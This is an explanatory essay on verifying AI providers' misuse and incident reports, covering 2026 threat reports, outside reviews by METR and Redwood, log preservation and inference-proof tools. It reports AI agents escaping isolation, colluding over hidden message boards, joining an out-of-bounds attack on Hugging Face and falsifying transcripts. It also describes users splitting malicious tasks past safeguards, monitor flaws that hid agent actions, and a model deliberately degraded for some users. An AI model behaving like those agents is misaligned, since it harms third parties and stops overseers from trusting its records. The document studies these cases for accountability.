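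A provider could make a rougher estimate from its own records, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose automatic filters found 1,750 of the 2,000 accounts, investigators working separately found 500, and 250 were on both lists. The filters caught half of the accounts that the investigators found. If they also caught half of the rest, there were about 3,500 accounts in total. This method tends to undercount, because the filters and the investigators both find careless people easily and may both miss careful ones.

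To check whether a ban stopped any harm, the provider could also follow up a random sample of cases after three months. It could report how long the misuse had lasted before the ban, what the user had achieved by then, whether he came back, and whether any victims had removed him from their systems. Other providers could check whether he had moved to their models. Anthropic already gives some of this information in individual cases, including unflattering details such as the virology platform's quick return, but readers can't tell how typical those cases are.

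### How the reports of 2026 compare

Anthropic published its 154-page September 2026 report on the 10th of that month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. For at least some cases, the report includes details that critics had found lacking in the GTG-1002 report. One case concerns a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people. Anthropic lists the operators' web domains, a network address and the names of the apps, so other investigators can look them up and app stores can compare them with their own records.

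The Russian espionage case in the same report has some outside support. The hackers had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, and Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July 2026. In both cases, the evidence outsiders can test is mostly about the attackers. Outsiders still can't test what Claude did for them.

Outside readers can test almost nothing in the biology cases, because Anthropic withheld the identifying details. Anthropic's report has no section on chemical weapons, and the closest entries are two of the biology cases, in which researchers worked on toxins and venoms. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the virology platform with affected AI labs and government authorities, who may be able to check them privately. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That complaint is fair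 for the biology cases, even if Anthropic was right to withhold the details.

Press coverage made these cases sound worse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Anthropic had said only that the work could support weapons development. It added that it was not alleging any intent to harm, and that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats aided by Claude. WDBO noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, when investors would be following such coverage.

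One number in the biology section is more informative than most. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Unlike a count of banned accounts, this finding includes the period, the group and how much of the activity was harmless.

OpenAI's regular reports tend to use more modest language. The Stack points out that the October 2025 edition described some of the malware as "low-to-mid maturity" and matched hackers' behaviour to MITRE's catalogue, which helps defenders compare it with what they have seen. The modest language makes it less likely that OpenAI is exaggerating the threat, but it also makes ChatGPT's contribution look small. OpenAI's propaganda cases are the easiest to check because the posts are public. Other researchers can study how the accounts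 behaved, though they can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote the posts.

OpenAI made a bolder claim on 30 September 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI said that people had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, on 24 and 25 July. It then found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and said it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

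OpenAI said the attempts to copy the model were "not necessarily successful", and the 4,000 users sent, on average, fewer than four of the suspicious requests each. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot AI but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to a single group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI didn't give a success rate, name the models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. In July, Moonshot had denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

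Independent researchers tested one part of this story. In early July, they showed that they could extract hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged their report, the same attacks no longer worked. This is good evidence that the weakness was real and that the companies responded, but it doesn't show who exploited the weakness or how much they took. Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot used a similar method against Claude gives OpenAI's account some support, but both companies compete with Moonshot and rely on their own logs.

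### Overstating the threat and understating the failure

OpenAI stressed that the people behind this campaign hadn't broken its encryption. But according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also closed a pathway that had let anyone with another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents without breaking the encryption. Two months after it had "fully disrupted" the campaign, OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same level of protection.

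Calling an attack "sophisticated" makes it sound more dangerous and also helps to excuse the company that failed to prevent it. Graham used the word when he explained to the House Homeland Security Committee why Anthropic had taken up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002. The group had hidden its location and split its work into harmless-looking pieces. But it had also simply claimed to be testing defences, and Magaziner thought that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise a flag immediately. That would also flag many honest security workers. Ten months after the November report, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which, if true, makes the attackers' skill a weaker excuse than it was.

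Success rates can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. That figure covers only the requests that were easiest to recognise. Anthropic adds that its safeguards worked less consistently when he split the job into smaller tasks, and he ended up with working tools for recording keystrokes and stealing passwords.

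In its summary of the biology cases, Anthropic says its filters "robustly guard content" of the kind they were designed to restrict, and cites the virology platform as an example. The filters did block the original request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. But Anthropic reports that Claude later wrote much of the code that sent such requests to more permissive models, because the developer described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. As the virus research advanced, Claude helped edit the write-ups.

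## What happened when outside investigators were let in?

In the cases so far, the public has mostly had to rely on a provider's reading of its own logs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine an incident in which its AI agents had hacked another company. Anthropic also opened internal records to outside researchers that year so they could study its models' risks in general. These reviews show what outsiders can find out and what a provider may stop them from publishing, though none concerned a customer's crime.

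### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

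OpenAI had planned to host the investigators on site for two days, from 29 to 31 July. It invited them back on 5 August to clear up questions about the data in their first report, and again on 15 August because their second report said the data were incomplete. They spent six days there in total.

The extra days improved the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily miss agents that read the messages but stayed out of the attack, so the sample might have made participation look more common than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts. The reviewers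 also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

To check that the new set was complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because pieces of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they could see only a little over 90 per cent of it. A sample of 100 is accurate only to within a few percentage points, but checking one is much better than taking the company's word. On the third visit, the reviewers discovered that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent, a mistake that might have remained in a report written after two days.

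The reviewers interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't replay the events because they couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts, and the reviewers couldn't rule out falsifications they hadn't noticed.

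### What the seven questions left out

OpenAI set the dates the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the reviewers: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed.

The first six questions resemble ones in a framework that METR had published the day before the agreement. METR's *Updates* describes the framework as an outline of what outside investigators should ask after an AI agent acts against human intent, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was the one most likely to yield an excuse, and the answer was partly mitigating. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't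 be broken into in the way the instructions require, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This explanation is relevant and probably right.

The OpenAI investigation did not cover three other questions in METR's framework: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. The period under investigation also mattered, because OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

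The investigation therefore provides a lot of information about what the models did, but very little about whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. In the invented poisoning, an equivalent review would let outsiders read all five weeks of chats but not ask about the employee who closed the matter in week three. There were practical reasons for a narrow scope, since three people had six days and OpenAI was still working out what had happened. But people who hear that independent investigators examined the incident may assume that they also examined OpenAI's conduct.

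OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the reviewers' work. Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication, and the terms of their review didn't include confirming its claims. Their access is therefore not a reason to trust OpenAI's report on points they didn't check.

### Analysing the records with OpenAI's own model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than the three reviewers could read in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the agents produced well over 1,000 pages. The reviewers checked samples by hand but admit that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

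Wijk and colleagues report that Sol made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript it was analysing. They worry that this made the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive, than they were. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on Sol. The reviewers saw no deliberately misleading analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed it.

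They also say the work could not have been done in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute. A partial remedy would be to repeat some of the analysis with another developer's model and see where the results differ. OpenAI might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a freely available model on its own machines.

The reviewers took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free credits for running Sol. They used roughly $400,000 worth on the investigation itself, which is less than 1 per cent of the around $71 million in commitments METR had raised in the six months to August. METR has more to lose if companies stop giving it access than if they stop giving it credits.

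### The fear of not being invited back

In a footnote, the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. They also write that they knew while investigating that they might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the seven questions.

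This is a conflict of interest by the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, although the secondary interest is respectable, because outside investigation probably does make AI safer and METR can't do it without access. The reviewers deserve credit for disclosing the problem, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than secrets, and the reviewers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such changes can leave a gentler impression without altering any result, as with the sponsored drug studies.

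CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports experts' concern that OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own reviewers. A company could pick people it expects to be sympathetic, or not invite reviewers back after a critical report. Even if it never does this, the possibility can affect what reviewers write.

But OpenAI twice extended the visit when the reviewers found fault with its data, which a company that only wanted an endorsement probably wouldn't have done. The published findings are also unflattering, including that agents joined the attack even though they knew it was out of bounds. If the reviewers had stayed away on principle, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

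The invented figures from earlier give some idea of how much the conflict matters. In that example, after a denial from the provider, there was still about a 27 per cent chance that the model had helped the poisoner. After a denial from an outside reviewer, the chance was about 5 per cent. If the hope of future invitations made the reviewer wrongly clear the model three times as often, the chance after her denial would rise to 12.5 per cent. Her denial would still be much more informative than the provider's. But even an honest reviewer can tell the public nothing about a question the provider has kept out of scope.

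### Redactions at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed from the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They also said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

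OpenAI set stricter terms for another project in the same weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. If such a summary doesn't mention some part of the system, readers can't tell whether the researchers found nothing wrong there or OpenAI removed what they found.

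The summary reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, so the public again had to rely on the company to know whether the vulnerabilities had been fixed, which was the most important question by then.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic

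Anthropic publishes risk reports on the dangers of its own models, and METR has reviewed several. METR (2026) said in May that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. Evidently, a reviewer can publicly criticize a company's argument even when it needs that company's cooperation.

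That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions.

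If Anthropic had used its veto to block a critical review, readers might not have known that the review existed. The reviews published under such terms may therefore be more favorable, on average, than all the reviews written.

The terms of outside access were already changing. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let investigators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A day later, in the post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.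 Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

### The missing evidence in the November assessment

METR's most extensive review at Anthropic began before that announcement. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that they held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

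METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same access might have reached a different number.

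Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller defence by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

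The first reason concerns money and the second public safety, but both are grounds for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted without seeing what Anthropic removed. It also isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Faster progress might please investors, but it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for a slowdown in September.

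Readers can still examine part of the argument. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the choice of method and models. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration is very uncertain, and because so much evidence is missing, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

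METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but said they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. KSL reports that METR, which had read both the public and private versions of the August report, said the public one understated the acceleration. Cotra went further, saying in a public comment that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, in which case they weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

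METR has also been looking into hacking incidents involving AI agents, in what The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as a separate inquiry. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on any incident involving Claude. Its list of updates up to 5 November includes none, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so it is weak evidence that no such findings were published.

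### The terms compared

The table compares four of these reviews. The entries on fees rely partly on METR's general policy of not accepting payment for its work, which KSL reports.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | OpenAI: monitoring pilot | Anthropic: October review | Anthropic: November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents, not OpenAI's conduct | Weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents | One section of a risk report | How much AI speeds up research |
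| Time | Six days, July and August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Brief; published 20 October 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; reviewers noted important gaps | Sensitive information; reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions | Any part, plus a veto; Anthropic used neither | Any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
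| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | No fee to METR | No fee | No fee; free tokens |
| Disagreement in public | Possible on the seven questions | Only within a broad summary | Only if Anthropic allowed publication | Yes, and METR did disagree |

A review without redactions isn't necessarily more open. The October reviewers had seen only a document in which Anthropic made its own case, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The November team had most of its best evidence redacted, partly because it had seen so much more. Readers need reviewers to be able to say what was missing and how much it mattered, and the monitoring pilot was the only case where they clearly couldn't.

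### If the user is a customer

These reviews covered a company's own experiments and research. To investigate the poisoning, reviewers would need to read a customer's private conversations, which the new terms at Anthropic don't allow. METR's six employees have employee-level access and can enter the office, but they can't see customer data, such as the poisoner's chats, or legally privileged information, such as a lawyer's memo about week three.

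Anthropic has good reason to protect its customers, and every additional person who holds their private chats adds some risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key for public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. In the monitoring pilot, the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Reviewers could read a suspect's chats in the same way once he consented or a court gave permission. Five weeks of one man's conversations would also be short enough for people to read without relying on the provider's model. Finding out whether he had a second account would be harder, because somebody would have to search other customers' data.

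A criminal case would complicate publication. Phoenix Ikner's trial is due to start in June 2027, and a detailed report on his ChatGPT messages might influence jurors. If reviewers waited for the verdict, the public would have only OpenAI's account for more than two years after the shooting. Reviewers could give their findings to the court first and publish later. But the provider shouldn't decide on the delay, because it may want secrecy that the police haven't asked for, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

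The reviewers would also need other skills. All seven questions about Hugging Face concerned what the agents did and why, which investigators could largely learn from the agents' transcripts. None was about what would have happened without the model. To answer that in the poisoning case, the team would need a toxicologist and help from the police.

In a biological attack, that expertise might come from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. CNA reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Caution makes sense because a careless report on biology could help an attacker, but a right to redact would be enough to remove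 dangerous details. A right to refuse publication would also let the company block a finding that its model helped.

The Tumbler Ridge families mainly dispute OpenAI's conduct, which the Hugging Face investigation did not cover. With 41 suits pending, OpenAI's lawyers would have reason to advise against inviting anyone to examine the decision not to call the police. There appears to be no public review of that decision by outsiders OpenAI invited. An official body with the power to demand the records could investigate without an invitation.

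## What records would an outside investigator need, and how could they be trusted?

An official investigator who can demand a provider's records still has to know which ones to request, and to request them before the provider deletes them. In the hypothetical poisoning case, the investigator could start with the chats visible on the suspect's phone, but a full inquiry would need most of the records in this table.

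| Record | What it would show in the poisoning |
|---|---|
| Full conversations, with the model's reasoning and any web pages it read | What the man asked, and whether the model repeated a page it had found or worked something out for him |
| Chats he deleted | Whether he tried to hide particular questions |
| Memory (facts the chatbot stores about a user between chats) | Whether an answer in week five relied on something he said in week one |
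| Exact model version and settings | Which model to test now |
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) | How the provider had told the model to handle questions about poisons |
| Safety-filter scores | How close the other chats came to a human review |
| Staff notes | What the reviewer read in week three, and why she closed the matter |
| Linked accounts | Whether he got answers on one account that the model had refused him on another |
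| Accounts with other providers | Whether a rival's model supplied the help that mattered |

An investigator would also need the filter scores, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the filter flags any conversation that scores above 0.80. If a dozen of the man's other chats scored between 0.75 and 0.80, the reviewer would have seen a pattern with a slightly lower threshold. If they all scored below 0.10, the filter failed to detect the danger, and lowering the threshold would have done little good.

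The version number also may not be enough to tell how the model behaved. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's June 2026 disclosure about its Fable model. If a classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models, the system would silently make Fable perform worse. Two customers on the same version could therefore get answers of different quality without knowing it. If the provider in the poisoning had a similar measure for questions about toxins, an investigator who tested the model from a fresh account might get better answers than the poisoner did.

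Ezell and colleagues would also have developers record what a model tried to do with each tool and what it got back. Such a record could strengthen a provider's defence that the information was public. A log of the model copying from the first result of a web search would support that defence much better than a general statement that the information is available online.

### One incident, three investigators

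*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and development history. Grey-box access covers the model's deployment, including logs, prompts, tool use and any documents the model could consult, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only what went in, what came out and when. In practice, investigators often have a mixture of these.

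In one invented example, a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has white-box access. It traces the steering to examples someone had planted in the data for the model's final training, and reports this with high confidence.

The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the firm's own policy checks ran as configured. These findings support a medium-confidence account of how the failure happened. A regulator with black-box access experiments on a substitute model and can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but can't tell whether the model or the inputs people gave it caused the advice. The provider has also updated the model since the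 incident, so the regulator's confidence is low.

These confidence levels measure only how much each party could see. A reader who ranked the three reports by confidence would trust the provider's most, even though the provider has a stake in whether people blame its training or the firm's files.

In the poisoning case, the police start with close to black-box access. Grey-box access would help them most, because they could use the logs, filter scores and staff notes to answer most questions about what the man did and how the company responded. They wouldn't need the weights if the provider let them test the same version of the model. White-box access would matter if someone suspected that a training mistake had weakened the model's refusals.

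### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime try to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, starting with what vanishes soonest:

1. The working memory of the AI chips, which later requests overwrite.
2. The context window, meaning everything the model had in front of it when it answered.
3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit.
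4. The ordinary memory of the servers.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing.
6. Searchable collections of documents, which change as people edit them.
7. Stored records of an agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of the model's development.

By the time the police arrest the poisoner, the first four kinds of record are long gone, except for whatever the provider copied into its logs. The weights and training data last longest, but people harmed by an incident can rarely get access to them. Nobody has tested this order on a large set of real cases, and company policy could change it. For example, a provider that retires old models quickly but keeps flagged chats for two years might lose the weights before the logs.

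Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. The logs would cover the model, its filters and other surrounding software. Developers could keep logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent reads weapons-related material, even before anyone reports a harm. They could also restrict which customers get agreements to store nothing.

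A provider can keep risky chats for longer only if it recognises the risk, and in the poisoning case the filter flagged just one conversation. To save the others, the police would need a preservation order, which requires a company to stop deleting particular records while investigators seek permission to read them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the authorities require a communications company to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. Lawyers could still dispute whether that law covers a chatbot.

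The order needs to arrive quickly. If the provider deletes chats after 30 days and the order arrives a week after the poisoning, about the first 12 days of the five weeks are gone. If it arrives another week later, most of week three is gone too, quite possibly including the conversation that the filter flagged.

### The New York Times and other people's chats

The best-known fight over preserving AI logs came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Some of the evidence might have been in chats that users later deleted. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted.

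OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order made it break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. The order didn't affect ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold much of what it had already stored.

The parties then argued about who could read the logs. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that mattered. Wang thought conversations without copied articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use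 defence, and she ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

Removing names and email addresses doesn't make a conversation anonymous. A woman who describes her illness, her employer and her divorce may be recognisable to anyone who knows her. Stored chats can also leak, and other litigants may ask for them. If people expect lawyers to read what they type, some will stop asking about the things they most need help with.

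In the poisoning, investigators would mainly read one man's chats, so the loss of privacy from reading them is fairly small. The loss from storing chats is larger, because the provider can't tell in advance which user will poison someone and so has to store everyone's. If it has 100 million users and ten a year become suspects in serious crimes, a longer default retention period would mean keeping ten million people's private conversations longer for every suspect. That seems a good reason to keep the default short and make preservation orders fast, even though some evidence will be lost.

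### Making a log hard to rewrite

An order to preserve records doesn't show whether the provider changed them before the order arrived. Cryptographic hashes can help with this. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different entries with the same hash. A provider could use hashes as follows:

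1. When the system writes a log entry, it adds a random number and computes the hash of the two together. Without the random number, someone could work out a short entry by guessing.
2. It joins this hash to the previous link in the chain and hashes the result, so that each link depends on every earlier entry: link for entry *n* = hash(link for entry *n* − 1, hash of entry *n*).
3. Every hour or every day, the provider sends the newest link to an outsider, such as a regulator or an auditor, who records when it arrived.
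4. After a harm, investigators recompute the chain from the provider's log and compare it with the links that the outsider holds.

If someone at the provider rewrote the reviewer's note after the woman died, every later link would change and the chain would no longer match. The outsider would see only meaningless strings, not the conversations. The provider could even delete a chat's text and keep its hash. Investigators would still know that an entry had existed on a particular day, and if the text and its random number survived on the man's phone, they could check both against the hash.

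The vendor Flux Point Studios sells a version that stores the final hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. In 2024, the start-up EQTY Lab proposed storing fingerprints of AI models the same way. Its co-founder said in *As more governments look at AI rules, Accenture tests software to help* (Albergotti, 2024) that a government agency or a company could hold the fingerprints instead, but that this would be more costly and complex. Either a blockchain or an outside holder would work for the poisoning, as long as the provider couldn't change the copy held outside.

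A matching chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after the provider lodged the link, not that the entries were true. If the reviewer wrote "read all chats, low risk" after reading one, the chain would still match, because it proves only that the note existed by that day. It would also match if the logging software had recorded the wrong model version.

The chain also doesn't show that the log was complete. The provider could leave out an entry before computing any hashes, or alter one in the hours before it sent the next link. To detect either, investigators would need records from outside the company, such as a chat on the man's phone that doesn't appear in the log.

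These gaps are less serious for the poisoning than they might seem. In week three, nobody at the provider knew that the man would kill someone, so nobody had much reason to falsify that note. The strong motive appeared after the death, when the chain would already protect the note. The chain offers much less protection against a standing practice, such as a rule that reviewers shouldn't write down their reasons.

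### Proving which model answered

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that investigators lack "model version attestation", a timestamped, checkable link between a model's behaviour and the exact version, settings and context that produced it. In the simplest approach, the provider would record which model version produced each reply and sign the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone could then confirm that the record came from the provider and had not been altered.

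A provider's signed statement about a specific model version could still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that such a statement comes from "the party whose cheating we want to detect". Special chips can instead attest to the software they are running, but then everyone has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Signed statements are still worth having, because a false one about a specific version would be much easier to punish than a vague press release.

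In early November 2026, Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a fingerprint that commits it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. After the model answers a request, the provider computes a mathematical proof that the reply came from those weights. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the reply can check the proof. *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model. Moonshot's customers might have learned from such a check that their replies didn't come from Moonshot's own model.

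Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's published model Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making the proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. That is still a lot of computing, but in February *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best available methods were thousands of times slower than normal use.

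A provider could wait to prove an answer until someone disputed it. Suppose the poisoner's chats came to 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each. At about 110 tokens a second, the speed Anthropic measured, a single high-end chip could produce all the proofs in around 80 minutes. Checking them would take less than two and a half hours.

FlashProve couldn't do this for a real suspect yet. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits Anthropic acknowledges. The system can't handle more than 1,024 tokens of context, and most real conversations are longer. It also proves what a special version of the model would do. That version uses whole-number arithmetic and never picks words at random, whereas chatbots normally use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness.

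This difference matters because, as *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains, floating-point results vary with the software and with the other requests being processed at the same time, and one changed word affects all the words after it. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic scored 192 stored replies from ordinary processing, and none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. If the provider in the poisoning case couldn't produce a proof, that alone wouldn't suggest it had lied.

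A successful proof can also cover less than it seems to. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. Solberg points out that if someone cuts off the end of a reply, the rest still passes as a shorter reply. In the poisoning case, the missing part might be a warning or the most dangerous instruction. Ticong notes that customers also need to get the model's fingerprint from a trusted source other than the provider, or they won't know which model it belongs to. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve with Claude.

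Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including where they stop, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and around 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

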